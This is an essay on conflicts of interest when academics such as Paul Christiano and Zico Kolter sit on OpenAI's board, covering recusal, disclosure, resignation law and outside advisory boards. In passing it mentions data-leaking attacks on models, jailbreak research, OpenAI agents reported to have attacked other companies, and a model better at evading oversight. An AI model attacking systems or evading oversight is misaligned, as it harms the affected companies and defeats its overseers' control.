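Three CAISI employees are also among the authors. If Christiano still advised CAISI, his recusal would bar him from its work on such a study, because that work is model evaluation. Kolter, who chairs the committee they both belong to, can be a senior author of the same study. A stricter rule for officials is reasonable, because they act with the government's authority and outsiders often can't repeat their tests. Other researchers can check a published paper, at least if they can get the data. But the restrictions on the two men differ more than their conflicts of interest do.

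### A flaw in three models

A hypothetical case shows how the remedies work together. A professor sits on an AI company's board. Her university laboratory is testing models that anyone can use, and finds an attack that makes them reveal users' private data. The attack works in 6% of attempts on her company's model, and in 5% and 10% on two rivals' models.

She first has to ask where the idea came from. If she had read about this weakness in her board papers, the study may be a misuse of confidential information, and passing the study to a colleague would only disclose that information further. She should stop and ask the company for permission. If a student thought of the attack and she had read nothing about it, the laboratory should keep dated notes that prove this.

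If the idea did not come from confidential company information, someone other than the director should run the full study, ideally a professor elsewhere with no ties to any of the three companies. It shouldn't be one of her students or junior researchers, who depend on her for money and references. The director can explain how the attack works and hand over her laboratory's code, but the new leader should choose the tests, oversee the scoring and decide whether to publish. Leaving out just her company's model would be worse than doing nothing, because her laboratory would then be investigating only her company's competitors.

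She should tell her university about the conflict before the work goes any further. The study's new leader should then tell all three companies about the flaw on the same day. The director's own company loses nothing by hearing at the same time as its rivals, provided that everyone hears promptly. She may still feel that loyalty obliges her to warn it first, since a leak of customers' data could do it serious damage, but a week's head start would let it fix its own model and then advertise it as the safest. It also should not receive details of its rivals' weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download, but not those on its competitors' private models.

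A company might argue that a loyal director would have shared everything she knew about its rivals. Before joining a board, a professor should therefore get it to agree in writing that it has no claim on her laboratory's results.

When a board discusses how to respond to a discovery from an academic director's laboratory, the director has an outside interest, because she would like the discovery to look important. She should answer the other directors' technical questions and then leave before they decide.

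Security researchers have a convention about when to publish. *SoK* (2026), a review of a US government contest in which AI systems looked for flaws in software, describes how the organisers privately told the people responsible for each program and withheld the details until there was a fix or 90 days had passed. When an attack works on three companies' models, the details should wait until the last company has fixed its model or until day 90, whichever comes first. If they were published as soon as the director's company had its fix, say on day 20, its rivals' users would be exposed to an attack that no longer worked on that company's model.

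AI models are harder to repair than software, so one of the companies may well have no fix by day 90. The study's leader should still publish the failure rates and a general description of the attack, but leave out the exact text that makes it work. Dziemian and colleagues similarly released 95 successful attacks on Qwen, a model anyone can download, after checking that the attacks didn't work on any of the companies' private models. If the director's company asks for more time because it is about to sell shares, the leader should refuse. If it asks because the repair is difficult, all three companies should get the same extension.

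Readers need more than the name of her university. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, a paper on attacks against AI agents, provide a good model. They report that one researcher leads a team at Zenity, a company that sells security for such agents, and that another has worked there. They explain what Zenity does, and add that it neither funded nor directed the research. They even mention that a student had a job at Intel. In the invented case, the statement should appear on the first page and tell readers that:

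- the professor is a director of one of the three companies and owes it a duty of loyalty
- she owns no shares in it, or how many she owns
- her laboratory found the attack, but she did not design the comparison, score it or decide when to publish
- the study used no confidential information from the company
- all three companies heard about the flaw on the same day, and none could change the paper.

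She should also stay on the author list if her contribution earned her a place. Removing her name would make the paper look more independent than it was.

### Whether recusal costs too much

These precautions are a lot of trouble, and they keep the person who understands the attack best away from the study's most important decisions. The problem gets worse as AI companies recruit more of the leading researchers. If every expert with a tie to a company stepped aside from every study of those companies' models, people who knew less would do most of the testing. An alternative that may seem better is to let the experts work, make them disclose their ties and trust readers to allow for the bias.

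But readers can't allow for a bias if they don't know how large it is. Suppose the professor had run the whole study herself and disclosed her board seat. If her choices made the 6% failure rate for her company's model a third lower than it should be, the true figure is 9%. If they halved it, the true figure is 12%, and her company's model is the worst of the three. She might also have been too hard on her company because she was anxious to look independent. If that raised the rate by half, the true figure is 4%, and her company's model is the best. Her disclosure gives readers a reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't help them choose between these figures.

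Something similar happened in the comments on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. One reader said he had softened his tone because he was now a director, and suggested that people work out what he would otherwise have written. Another agreed that the role might have softened the statement, but found it stark compared with his earlier writing, perhaps because the danger had become more immediate. Although both knew about the board seat, neither could say how much it had affected what he wrote.

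Recusal silences experts less than it seems to, because a person who steps aside from a decision or a study can still speak. In November 2026 Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. He was speaking as a private citizen (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. His recusal in government did not prevent him from saying these things, but it does prevent him from testing the companies' models for the government, which would be more useful to it than another interview.

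The professor should give up the choices that readers can't check, such as which tests to leave out and when to publish, and keep doing the work they can check. For example, if she publishes the code for an attack after the companies have fixed the flaw it exploits, anyone can run the code to see whether it works, regardless of which board she sits on.

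## Whether a sitting director can remain an independent critic

Paul Christiano's call for AI companies to pause improvements to their training algorithms applies to OpenAI as much as to its competitors. As of early September 2026, Zico Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's security incidents that summer. Both men owe the same duties to the same charity, so those duties can't fully explain why Christiano has said more.

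It is hard to say whether either of them is still an independent critic, partly because a director may be independent in one sense and not in another.

### Four conditions of independence

A critic is fully independent if nobody controls what she says, she has no incentive to soften it, she may use whatever she knows, and her audience can tell that she is speaking freely.

| Condition | Question to ask | Someone who fails it |
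|---|---|---|
| Freedom from control | Can anyone forbid or edit what she says? | A press officer whose manager approves every statement |
| Freedom from incentives | Would being blunt cost her anything she values? | A professor whose laboratory depends on the company's grants |
| Freedom to use knowledge | May she say what she knows? | A lawyer who once advised the company |
| Audience trust | Can listeners tell that she is speaking freely? | An honest researcher who turns out to have a secret contract with the company |

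Dean Ball meets only some of these conditions, since he controls what goes into his newsletter but depends on OpenAI for his salary. A professor with no ties to any AI company comes close to meeting all four, but she may know too little about a company to make much use of her freedom to criticise it. A director learns a lot about the company but is allowed to repeat very little of it.

A director may have unselfish reasons to soften her criticism. If she wants AI to be safer, she has a good reason to stay on friendly terms with the managers, since they may tell her more and take her advice more seriously. People familiar with nonprofit boards often say that a director should raise her concerns privately, because she can talk directly to the people who can fix the problem. This is usually good advice in a single dispute. But a director who follows it every time will never criticise the company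 in public, and because her motive is decent, she may not notice how much criticism she is withholding.

A board seat makes an academic's praise for the company less believable and her criticism more so. Sam Altman complained about the weight of a director's criticism in 2023, when he objected to Helen Toner's paper. Readers can also infer much less from an academic's silence once she joins the board.

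When a director rarely criticises her company, readers may be able to trust her criticism as much as an outsider's but learn almost nothing from her silence. Suppose a company launches 100 products, 50 of them recklessly. An outside professor criticises 40 of the reckless launches and none of the careful ones. Of the other 60 launches, 10 were reckless, so when she is silent about a launch, readers can lower their estimate that it was reckless from 50% to about 17%. An equally expert director criticises only 5 launches, all of them reckless. Of the other 95, 45 were reckless, so when she is silent, readers can lower their estimate only to 47%.

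### Kolter's record

Before Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, his best-known criticism of AI companies was technical. The attacks his team published in 2023 worked on ChatGPT and its competitors' chatbots, and anyone could read how they were done. He has continued this kind of work, and the Gray Swan study he co-wrote in 2026 reported failure rates for named OpenAI models. He seems to have kept most of his freedom to publish technical criticism since becoming a director.

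He also speaks freely about AI in general. In his interview with O'Brien in November 2025, he said very few people had anticipated "the explosion of risks that are emerging right now". He wanted people to worry about everyday harms as well as threats to humanity's existence.

He was much more reserved about OpenAI itself. He told O'Brien that the company's new agreements with California and Delaware largely confirmed powers his committee already had, and he would not say whether it had ever used them to stop a release. The same article mentions that a California couple were suing OpenAI over the death of their teenage son, who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. It quotes Kolter speaking only in general terms about AI and mental health. Few directors of any company would discuss such a lawsuit while it was going on, but an outside expert on AI safety could have said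 what he thought of the chatbot's behaviour.

The security incidents of summer 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, were a harder test of whether a director can remain an independent critic. A TechCrunch article reprinted by Ammon News, *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. TechCrunch asked OpenAI for his view of the company's approach to safety and received no response.

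Christiano's appointment became public on September 9. The same day, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI a series of questions, including when the Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in overseeing the company's response. Kolter could not have answered those two questions without his committee's permission.

But his silence went further than the duty of confidentiality required. OpenAI and METR had by then published a good deal about the attack. Relying only on those reports, he could have said that it was a mistake to let the test continue after staff noticed suspicious activity, or that it was a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

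Kolter may have had respectable reasons for not commenting publicly. The committee he chairs may have been examining the incidents, and announcing his verdict early would have been unfair to the staff involved. He may also have thought he could achieve more by talking to managers. Or OpenAI may prefer its directors to leave such matters to the press office, in which case he is not free from control. TechCrunch asked the company for his opinion, which would fit that last explanation but is weak evidence for it, since reporters often contact a company about its directors and Kolter may simply dislike giving interviews.

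Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, said in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (July 24, 2026) that OpenAI should share "far more details" of the incident so others could learn from it. She also wanted companies to reveal more about how they use their own AI internally, not only how they test products before release. She didn't need confidential information to say this, and a sitting director could have said it too.

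### Christiano's record

When Christiano joined the board, he published a statement saying that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but cautioned that these figures were his own beliefs and not the output of a precise model. He expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if companies built it without better ways to align it, and he thought most people could then die.

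It is very unusual for a new director to write this about the business his board controls. Few, if any, new airline directors would say that the whole industry, including their own airline, was failing to prevent crashes.

But Christiano was careful to limit his criticism. He wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". When he mentioned recent incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved, he referred to "public evidence" and did not mention that some of the agents were OpenAI's.

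His advice to judge companies by results is a sensible response to the problem of trust. He was in effect telling people not to treat his presence on the board as proof that OpenAI was safe. But near the end of the same statement, he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders were taking the issues. Outsiders can't verify that, so by his own standard readers should give it very little weight.

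He has said much more since then. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto, where he said the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, according to Constantin. His interview with Dwarkesh Patel came about a week later.

Christiano told Patel that the chance of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin's headline gave this as "about 10%", which would mean that Christiano's estimate had more than doubled in the ten weeks since he joined the board. It may have risen by less, or not at all, because people often compare small risks by their ratio. A risk of 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%, so 4% is already more like 10% than like 1%.

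He had become more worried, however. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to a finding by METR. He also thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. An outsider could have cited the same mathematical results. But by November he had also had two months to read whatever OpenAI gives its safety committee. Listeners could not tell how much that had contributed to his alarm, and he might find it hard to tell too. By giving public reasons, he at least let others check whether those reasons justified his conclusion.

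Christiano's most pointed comments about OpenAI concerned security. By Constantin's account, he described unsophisticated intruders who had reached the workplace messaging service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, and had enough access to extract most of the work on algorithms. Christiano argued that an adversary could steal this work and race ahead if the companies later slowed down for safety. He thought fixing the problem would take at least some months, and possibly six to twelve.

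Christiano probably revealed little or nothing that he had learned as a director. Patel himself brought up researchers who had used Claude to get into OpenAI's internal code, so part of the story was already public. Christiano also didn't talk about the board's discussions. According to Constantin, he said that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he didn't say what anyone's position was.

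In the same interview, Christiano told Patel that "our risk assessment and governance" were probably not mature enough to notice when things started to go wrong. "Our" may have referred to the whole industry or to society, but his own committee is a large part of how OpenAI governs risk. If he meant to include it, he was admitting that it might fail at its main task.

Christiano spoke as a private citizen, which made it clear that his opinions were not OpenAI's policy, but people still noticed his board seat. Constantin's headline called him an "OpenAI board member" and left out his name. The seat probably got his warning more attention than it would have received if he were still only a government adviser.

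### The argument over Christiano's appointment

When Christiano announced that he was joining the board, people who work on AI safety argued online about whether he should have. Three of their positions were about public speech.

The harshest critic, like Christiano, had once been affiliated with OpenAI, and thought the affiliation had led both of them to behave with less integrity than they should have. The critic believed that AI companies have captured much of the AI safety movement, and that anyone who wants to undo this must at least be willing to describe the companies honestly. The critic took Christiano's decision as a commitment not to do so, and resigned from Constellation, an AI safety organisation where Christiano's ideas are influential.

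This prediction was only partly right. A man who had promised to protect OpenAI's reputation would be very unlikely to have told a popular podcast that amateurs could steal its most valuable work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, described the interview as an urgent message and recommended listening to all of it. Mowshowitz often criticises AI companies, so he was hard to satisfy.

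The critic could reply that describing the companies honestly includes saying, as well as describing the danger, whether OpenAI's leaders are trustworthy and keep their promises, and whether the company's safety committee has done its job. Christiano does not appear to have said much in public about any of these since he joined, apart from the encouraging sentence in his statement.

Another participant thought it might be reasonable for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice to join powerful institutions and give them good advice, while others stayed outside and spoke freely. This person believed that Christiano had already given up his public voice when he went to work for the government, so he had little more to lose by joining OpenAI.

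Giving up an independent public voice for influence makes sense if the influence is real and other people can replace the lost voice. Outsiders can't easily judge the influence, because the committee's work is confidential. Another participant in the discussion, who often wanted to know what Christiano thought of new ideas, looked for a writer with similar views who still published often, but found no close match. The same participant thought it was crazy that experts should have to choose between influence and an independent public voice.

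Christiano's later interviews suggest that the choice is less stark than either of them assumed. He kept speaking publicly after he joined the board, and has reached a larger audience since. He seems to have given up only the freedom to comment on OpenAI's particular decisions. This is a smaller loss, but those decisions are the subject he now knows most about.

The third position was that readers should allow for Christiano having softened his tone. He appears to have told them this himself, since one commenter joked that Christiano's only remark about tone was that he had made it even gentler.

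Readers can only guess how much Christiano has softened his language, so they might do better to concentrate on his figures and recommendations. A director can replace "terrifying" with "concerning" without lying, but writing 4% when he believes 12% would be a lie. Recommendations are also hard to soften by accident. Constantin quotes him as saying of improving algorithms, "They should stop that right now", which leaves little room for interpretation. The method isn't perfect, because a director can still choose which figures to publish and how prominently, and in September Christiano put his in a footnote.

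### Criticism of the industry and of one's own company

Kolter and Christiano have both continued to talk about the dangers of AI, and Christiano has said that OpenAI shares the industry's failings. It is much harder to find either of them saying that a particular OpenAI decision was wrong, although they had at least three good opportunities in 2026.

The incident at Hugging Face was one of them, and the release of GPT-6 Astra was another. Senator Blumenthal's office asked why OpenAI, only weeks after its agents had attacked other companies, had deployed a model that was better at evading oversight. Anyone who had read OpenAI's safety report could have offered an opinion on that question.

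The dismissal of three safety researchers around the beginning of October was the last. They addressed their open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, so its members had more reason than most people to respond. Besides defending the researchers' conduct, Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to back away from outside auditors, and to keep the promise Altman made on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They also asked it to stop any development that would make models still harder to monitor. OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals, as CBS News reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Neither Kolter nor Christiano appears to have answered the letter in public.

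They may well have answered it in private. The dismissals were also an unusually awkward subject, because a director who sided with the researchers might have strengthened a legal claim against OpenAI, and one who sided with the company might have damaged three people's careers based on evidence they could not see.

The release of Astra raises a different problem. According to TechCrunch's article in Ammon News, the committee has the final say on new models. If that is right, Kolter's committee let Astra go ahead, and he could not have criticised the release without criticising his own work. Christiano joined six days later and had no part in the release, but if he had criticised it, he would have started his new job by publicly faulting his chair.

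Any director who takes part in a decision has this difficulty, and more legal freedom would not remove it. A judge has a similar one. Nobody expects her to tell a newspaper what she thinks of a case before she decides it, and people regard her as more independent because she keeps quiet. Perhaps members of a safety committee should also keep quiet while a decision is pending. But a judge normally publishes her reasons afterwards, and other people can then criticise them. The Safety and Security Committee did not publish its reasons for letting Astra go ahead, so the public knows neither its members' opinions nor the committee's.

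A director can partly get around limits on public criticism by stating a general rule, which allows criticism of a company without discussing its particular decisions. For example, if Christiano says that no company should improve its algorithms while its security is poor, and it is publicly known that OpenAI's security is poor, listeners can infer that OpenAI should stop improving its algorithms.

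Stating a general rule works until the company disputes the facts. OpenAI could announce in January that it had repaired its security, so the director's rule no longer applied. As a director, he might know whether that was true. If it was false, he could tell the board but probably not the public, and his rule would then be of little use to anyone outside the company. An outside expert would be free to contradict OpenAI but might not know enough to do so.

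### What so few cases can show

Two directors are a very small sample, and neither provides a clean comparison. We can't know what Kolter would have said about the Hugging Face incident if he had not joined the board. He might have written a furious article, or he might equally have spent the summer on his research and said nothing, as most computer science professors presumably did.

Comparing what a person said before and after joining a board does not solve the problem, because other things change too. Christiano became a federal official in 2024 and seems to have written much less in public after that. Within ten weeks of joining OpenAI's board, he had published a stark warning, given three lectures and recorded a long interview. He probably spoke up because he thought the danger had become urgent, which was also why he joined, but a simple comparison would suggest that board service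 had made him more outspoken.

People who accept a board seat may also differ from those who refuse one. If a company approaches 10 blunt experts and 10 tactful ones, the blunt ones might decline because they distrust the company, while the tactful ones accept. A year later, the directors would be much gentler in public than the experts who declined, but since they were gentler before they joined, the board seat may not have changed any of them. The same difference could appear if the company never approached the blunt experts.

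The OpenAI Foundation chose Christiano, who holds alarming opinions about AI, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted only reassuring opinions. But it praised him for what he had said about "the industry's safeguards" and did not mention any criticism of OpenAI in particular. It might never have invited a researcher who was equally worried about AI but had spent years accusing Altman of dishonesty.

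Kolter and Christiano also both sit on a charity's board, so their record is weak evidence about directors who owe their duties to stockholders. Some professors do owe such duties, but they may be a poor guide too. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, joined Amazon's board in 2024, after dismissing fears of an AI catastrophe for about a decade. If he plays down the danger today, he may just be repeating what he thought before he joined.

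## Leaving the board, or advising from outside it

Helen Toner has described the conduct of OpenAI's leaders far more bluntly than Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano has, but mostly after she left the board. A researcher who finds a director's duties too restrictive can resign and then speak, or can decline the board seat and join an outside advisory body, whose members owe the company no director's duties. Either choice gives the researcher more freedom to criticise, but it means giving up a vote on the board and much of what a director could learn.

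### What ends on resignation and what continues

A Delaware director may resign at any time by notifying the corporation, and the other directors cannot refuse. Once she has left, she has no vote, no right to see board papers and no general duty to promote the company's interests. She may lobby for a law the company opposes or advise its customers to buy from someone else, as long as she has not signed a contract forbidding it and does not use confidential information.

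A director's duty of confidentiality continues after she resigns. If she read in March that a model had failed a safety test and resigned in April, she still may not reveal the failure in May. If the company publishes the result in June, she can criticise the company as harshly as she likes without worrying that her colleagues will call her disloyal.

In some circumstances, resigning may itself be a breach of duty. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Eckstein and Granov, 2024) discusses two Delaware rulings from 2013 that left this possibility open. In the first, three independent directors of Puda Coal discovered that the chairman had taken and sold most of the company's assets. They resigned instead of suing to recover the assets, which left him as the only director. The judge refused to dismiss the stockholders' claims against them. In the second case, directors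 of Fuqi resigned one after another while management obstructed an investigation, and two said openly that they left because of the obstruction. The judge let that case go ahead too.

Eckstein and Granov argue that these rulings discourage directors from resigning in protest, because neither judge explained when a resignation becomes a breach. That remains unclear, but the stockholders were complaining about the directors' inaction, not about anything they had disclosed. Under either ruling, a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would face little risk if she warned an attorney general and then resigned, leaving a committee that could still function. She would face greater risk if she resigned the night before a release that only she had the knowledge to stop.

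Leaving the board also does not excuse what a director did while on it. Eckstein and Granov cite a judge who compared directors who claim otherwise to a pilot who aims a full airliner at a mountain, bails out and denies responsibility because he was not at the controls when it crashed.

### From near silence to sworn testimony

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it told the public only that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. When Toner left the board later that month, she wrote on X that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, not about slowing down its work, but she gave no examples. Tasha McCauley, who left at the same time, said almost nothing in public.

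Six months later, on May 26, 2024, the two published their article in *The Economist*. They argued that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, and wrote that several senior leaders had privately told the board about grave concerns and believed Altman had created a toxic culture of lying.

This probably breached their duty of confidentiality, because what executives tell a board in private is normally confidential, even after a director leaves. Toner and McCauley could say they were defending OpenAI's mission, but only the board could authorise the disclosure. OpenAI does not appear to have sued them. A lawsuit would have let their lawyers question Altman under oath, and OpenAI had promised only three days earlier to stop enforcing most of its bans on criticism by former employees. A former director may therefore get away with more than the law permits when a lawsuit would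 embarrass the company, but a cautious professor could not count on that.

Two of OpenAI's new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in the same magazine. They cited an outside law firm's review, which had concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI had published only a summary of this review. The company could choose which confidential findings to quote, but Toner and McCauley had no right to quote the rest.

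Toner gave more detail on The TED AI Show two days after the article. She said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said she could share the dispute over her 2023 paper as an example because the press had already reported it widely, which implies there were others she did not feel free to share.

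In May 2026 the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit heard sworn testimony from both women, with Toner's played from a recorded deposition (Lopatto, 2026). Toner said that directors were routinely not told about major developments, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). The former directors blamed the dismissal on a "pattern of behavior" that included "resistance to board oversight", Bloomberg Government reports.

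In 2024 Toner spoke only of inaccurate information about safety processes. Two years later McCauley gave a specific example. She said Altman had wrongly told the board that, according to OpenAI's legal department, GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review by the internal safety board before its launch in India. A news story reposted by Sarkari Forms reports that she also accused him of fostering a "culture of lying and culture of deceit".

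Journalists had already reported on the Indian test in 2025. But they relied partly on anonymous sources, whereas McCauley was a named witness who could have been prosecuted for lying.

### What a court can compel

In an American lawsuit, either side can issue a subpoena, an order that requires a person to testify. Neither a promise of secrecy to the company nor a director's ordinary duty of confidentiality excuses her from answering, though the judge can close the courtroom or seal a document to protect a trade secret, and the company can usually still keep its lawyers' advice private. A former director who already wanted to tell the truth might welcome a subpoena, because the company can hardly call her disloyal for obeying it. Sitting directors must obey subpoenas too. In the same trial, Kolter answered questions about his committee's interventions that he had refused to answer for a reporter.

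However, a witness answers only what the lawyers ask. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest and had abandoned the nonprofit's mission, so they had little reason to ask about times when OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Musk also owned a competing AI company. The testimony came two and a half years after the dismissal, and OpenAI had released several newer generations of models by then.

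Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, lost his lawsuit against the company because he sued too late. All nine jurors reached that finding on May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue, and that the jury found he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. He sued in 2024.

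Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether the deadline had passed was a question of fact, and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)).

The jury never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* points out, so the verdict does not show whether Toner and McCauley were right about Altman. If the judge had dismissed the case before trial because it was filed too late, the public would probably have heard much less from either of them. Oversight should not depend on a very rich person with a grievance bringing a lawsuit, as Musk did here.

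### When a company must explain a resignation

The law sometimes requires an explanation much sooner. If a director of a company listed in the United States resigns, or refuses to stand again, because she disagrees with its operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows this, the company must say so. It does this under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, a report that companies file with the SEC after important events. The steps are:

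1. Within four business days, the company files the date of the resignation, the director's committee positions and a brief description of the disagreement.
2. It gives the director a copy.
3. She may reply with a letter saying whether she agrees with the description and, if not, why.
4. The company must file her letter within two business days of receiving it.

The third step is the most useful to a critic because it lets her correct the company in a public document. It does not clearly release her from her duty of confidentiality, so she would be wise to describe the disagreement without revealing details of a secret test.

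Until August 2004, a company had to disclose a departing director's disagreement only if the director wrote a letter about it and asked for publication. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, note that in one set of 168 resignations by directors over disputes, from 1995 to 2006, more than 42% came from the last two years. The rule change probably accounts for part of the rise, though scandals such as Enron may also have made directors quicker to quarrel.

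At large companies, such disclosures are now extremely rare. Eckstein and Granov reviewed 54,404 Form 8-K filings by companies in the S&P 500 share index from 2016 to 2024. They found 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives, of which the companies attributed only four (about 0.1%) to a disagreement. Even in those cases, the dispute had often already become public.

Most people leave boards because they are old, busy or tired of meetings, so companies did not necessarily hide the other 3,821 disagreements. Eckstein and Granov offer a few examples of suspicious silence, including Peter Thiel's departure from Meta's board in 2022. The company's filing mentioned no disagreement, but reporters later wrote that he had objected to how much effort it spent on the metaverse. He may have had other reasons for going. Directors seldom leave for one reason alone, and a company can take advantage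 of that ambiguity.

Investors can learn something even when a director leaves without explaining why. *The dark side of outside directors*, by Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010), reports that companies did worse after an outside director left unexpectedly, and were more likely to have to correct their accounts. But without an explanation, investors can't tell what is wrong. If a safety expert left an AI company's board, investors might suspect a dangerous model when she had quarrelled with the chair about money.

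No equivalent rule covers nonprofits. An American charity names its directors on its annual tax return, Form 990, but does not have to explain there why any of them left. OpenAI's nonprofit therefore had no duty under Item 5.02 to explain Toner's departure in 2023.

A stock market listing would only partly close this gap. If OpenAI Group listed its shares, it would have to disclose a disagreement that led one of its directors to resign. But Kolter and Christiano, OpenAI's two safety specialists, are not directors of the Group, which keeps them independent of stockholders but also means that OpenAI would not have to explain their resignations. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026, so the disclosure rule covers its directors, though not the trustees who can choose most of them.

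### What dissent costs a director

In her 2010 paper *Are Dissenting Directors Rewarded?*, Cassandra Marshall found that directors who resigned in protest suffered a net loss of 85% of their board seats over the next five years, according to Eckstein and Granov.

Eckstein and Granov give the 85% figure without the sample size or a comparison with similar directors who left quietly. The comparison matters because directors usually quarrel with companies that are in trouble, and other companies may avoid anyone who sat on a failing board, whether or not they protested. Some directors also retire. The figure therefore doesn't show how much speaking out harms a director.

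Agrawal and Chen (2017), in *Boardroom brawls*, studied disputes that led directors to resign. Gerdes describes an early draft of the paper in a University of Alabama article, also titled *Boardroom Brawls*. Agrawal and Chen collected about 1,100 director resignations that came with a letter, from 1994 to 2006, and identified 181 that a dispute had caused. The companies' share prices fell significantly on the news, and the companies had often been performing poorly. These findings suggest that stockholders may lose money when a director leaves over a dispute, but they don't show how leaving affects the director. At the time of Gerdes's article, Agrawal and Chen were still working on a separate study of how the directors fared.

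The fall in the share price does not necessarily harm the company in the long run. Dewally and Peck compared 52 outside directors whose resignations the press announced between 1990 and 2003 with 52 who left quietly. About half of the first group criticised the company, and the others mostly said they were busy. In the six months after the announcements, the companies that directors had criticised replaced managers more often, and their shares did better than the market. This is encouraging for a director who hopes her protest will change something, but the finding is based on only about 26 critics.

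Directors who dissent without resigning may fare differently. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao studied how individual directors of Chinese companies voted between 2004 and 2012. Dissenters eventually received more outside directorships and were less likely to face regulatory penalties than directors on the same board who did not object, so the company's troubles could not explain the difference.

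But dissenters may first lose the seat they have. Roberto (2018), in *Boards of Directors*, quotes a study by Juan Ma and Ithai Stern which found that dissenters were more than twice as likely as other directors to be dismissed from the board where they had dissented, and that women who dissented were at greater risk than men. These results are compatible, because a board may dismiss a director for dissenting and another company may later hire her because she proved she could think for herself.

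None of these studies looks at professors separately, and I would expect the career penalty to matter less to them.

A professor's salary, laboratory and students do not depend on being invited onto another board. Toner, for example, now runs her Georgetown research centre despite having voted to dismiss a famous chief executive and criticised him in public. One case proves little, especially since a policy think tank may value a reputation for standing up to AI companies more than a computer science department would.

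An AI company can also stop giving a professor early access to its models or free computing power, and it may hire fewer of her students. She may lose friends. She may also lose her influence over the company's decisions, which a researcher worried about AI may mind most. Studies that count board seats don't measure any of these losses.

### Axon's ethics board and Meta's Oversight Board

A researcher might avoid a director's duties by advising a company from outside. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included the law professors Barry Friedman of New York University and Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. The board discussed products with the company before launch and published reports, but it could not block anything. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition in body cameras, and Axon agreed not to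 do so for the time being.

In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Within days Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the twelve members resigned in June. In a joint public statement, they explained why, described their earlier advice and accused Axon of trading on the tragedy.

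A company director who published her board's vote and her colleagues' objections would very probably breach her duty of confidentiality. Axon's advisers did not owe a director's duty of confidentiality, and they told the public exactly what they had disagreed about. Smith paused the project at almost the same time. Other people had also criticised the drones, so the resignations may not have been decisive, but they probably made the plan harder for him to defend.

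The advisers were free to criticise Axon but had little power over it. Smith could ignore their vote, and after they left, Axon replaced the board with an advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition. Friedman could still object as an outsider, but he no longer chaired a board that Axon had promised to consult.

Meta's Oversight Board has more power over a narrower subject. The company, then called Facebook, created it to review decisions about what people may post, and it began taking cases in 2020. Meta pays for the board through a separate trust, and several members are professors. Meta must follow the board's decision on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's recommendations about general policy, but must respond to them publicly.

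Members must keep their deliberations, including how they voted, and users' private information confidential. A small panel considers each case, and the board does not reveal who was on it. The published decision gives the board's reasons and describes any minority view without naming who held it. OpenAI's SSC could publish its disagreements in the same way after a model's release, leaving out technical secrets.

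The Oversight Board also criticises Meta by name. In 2021 it said the company had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. In April 2025 it said Meta had hastily announced major changes to its rules on hateful speech. Meta's directors could hardly have published such statements without the agreement of the rest of the company's board.

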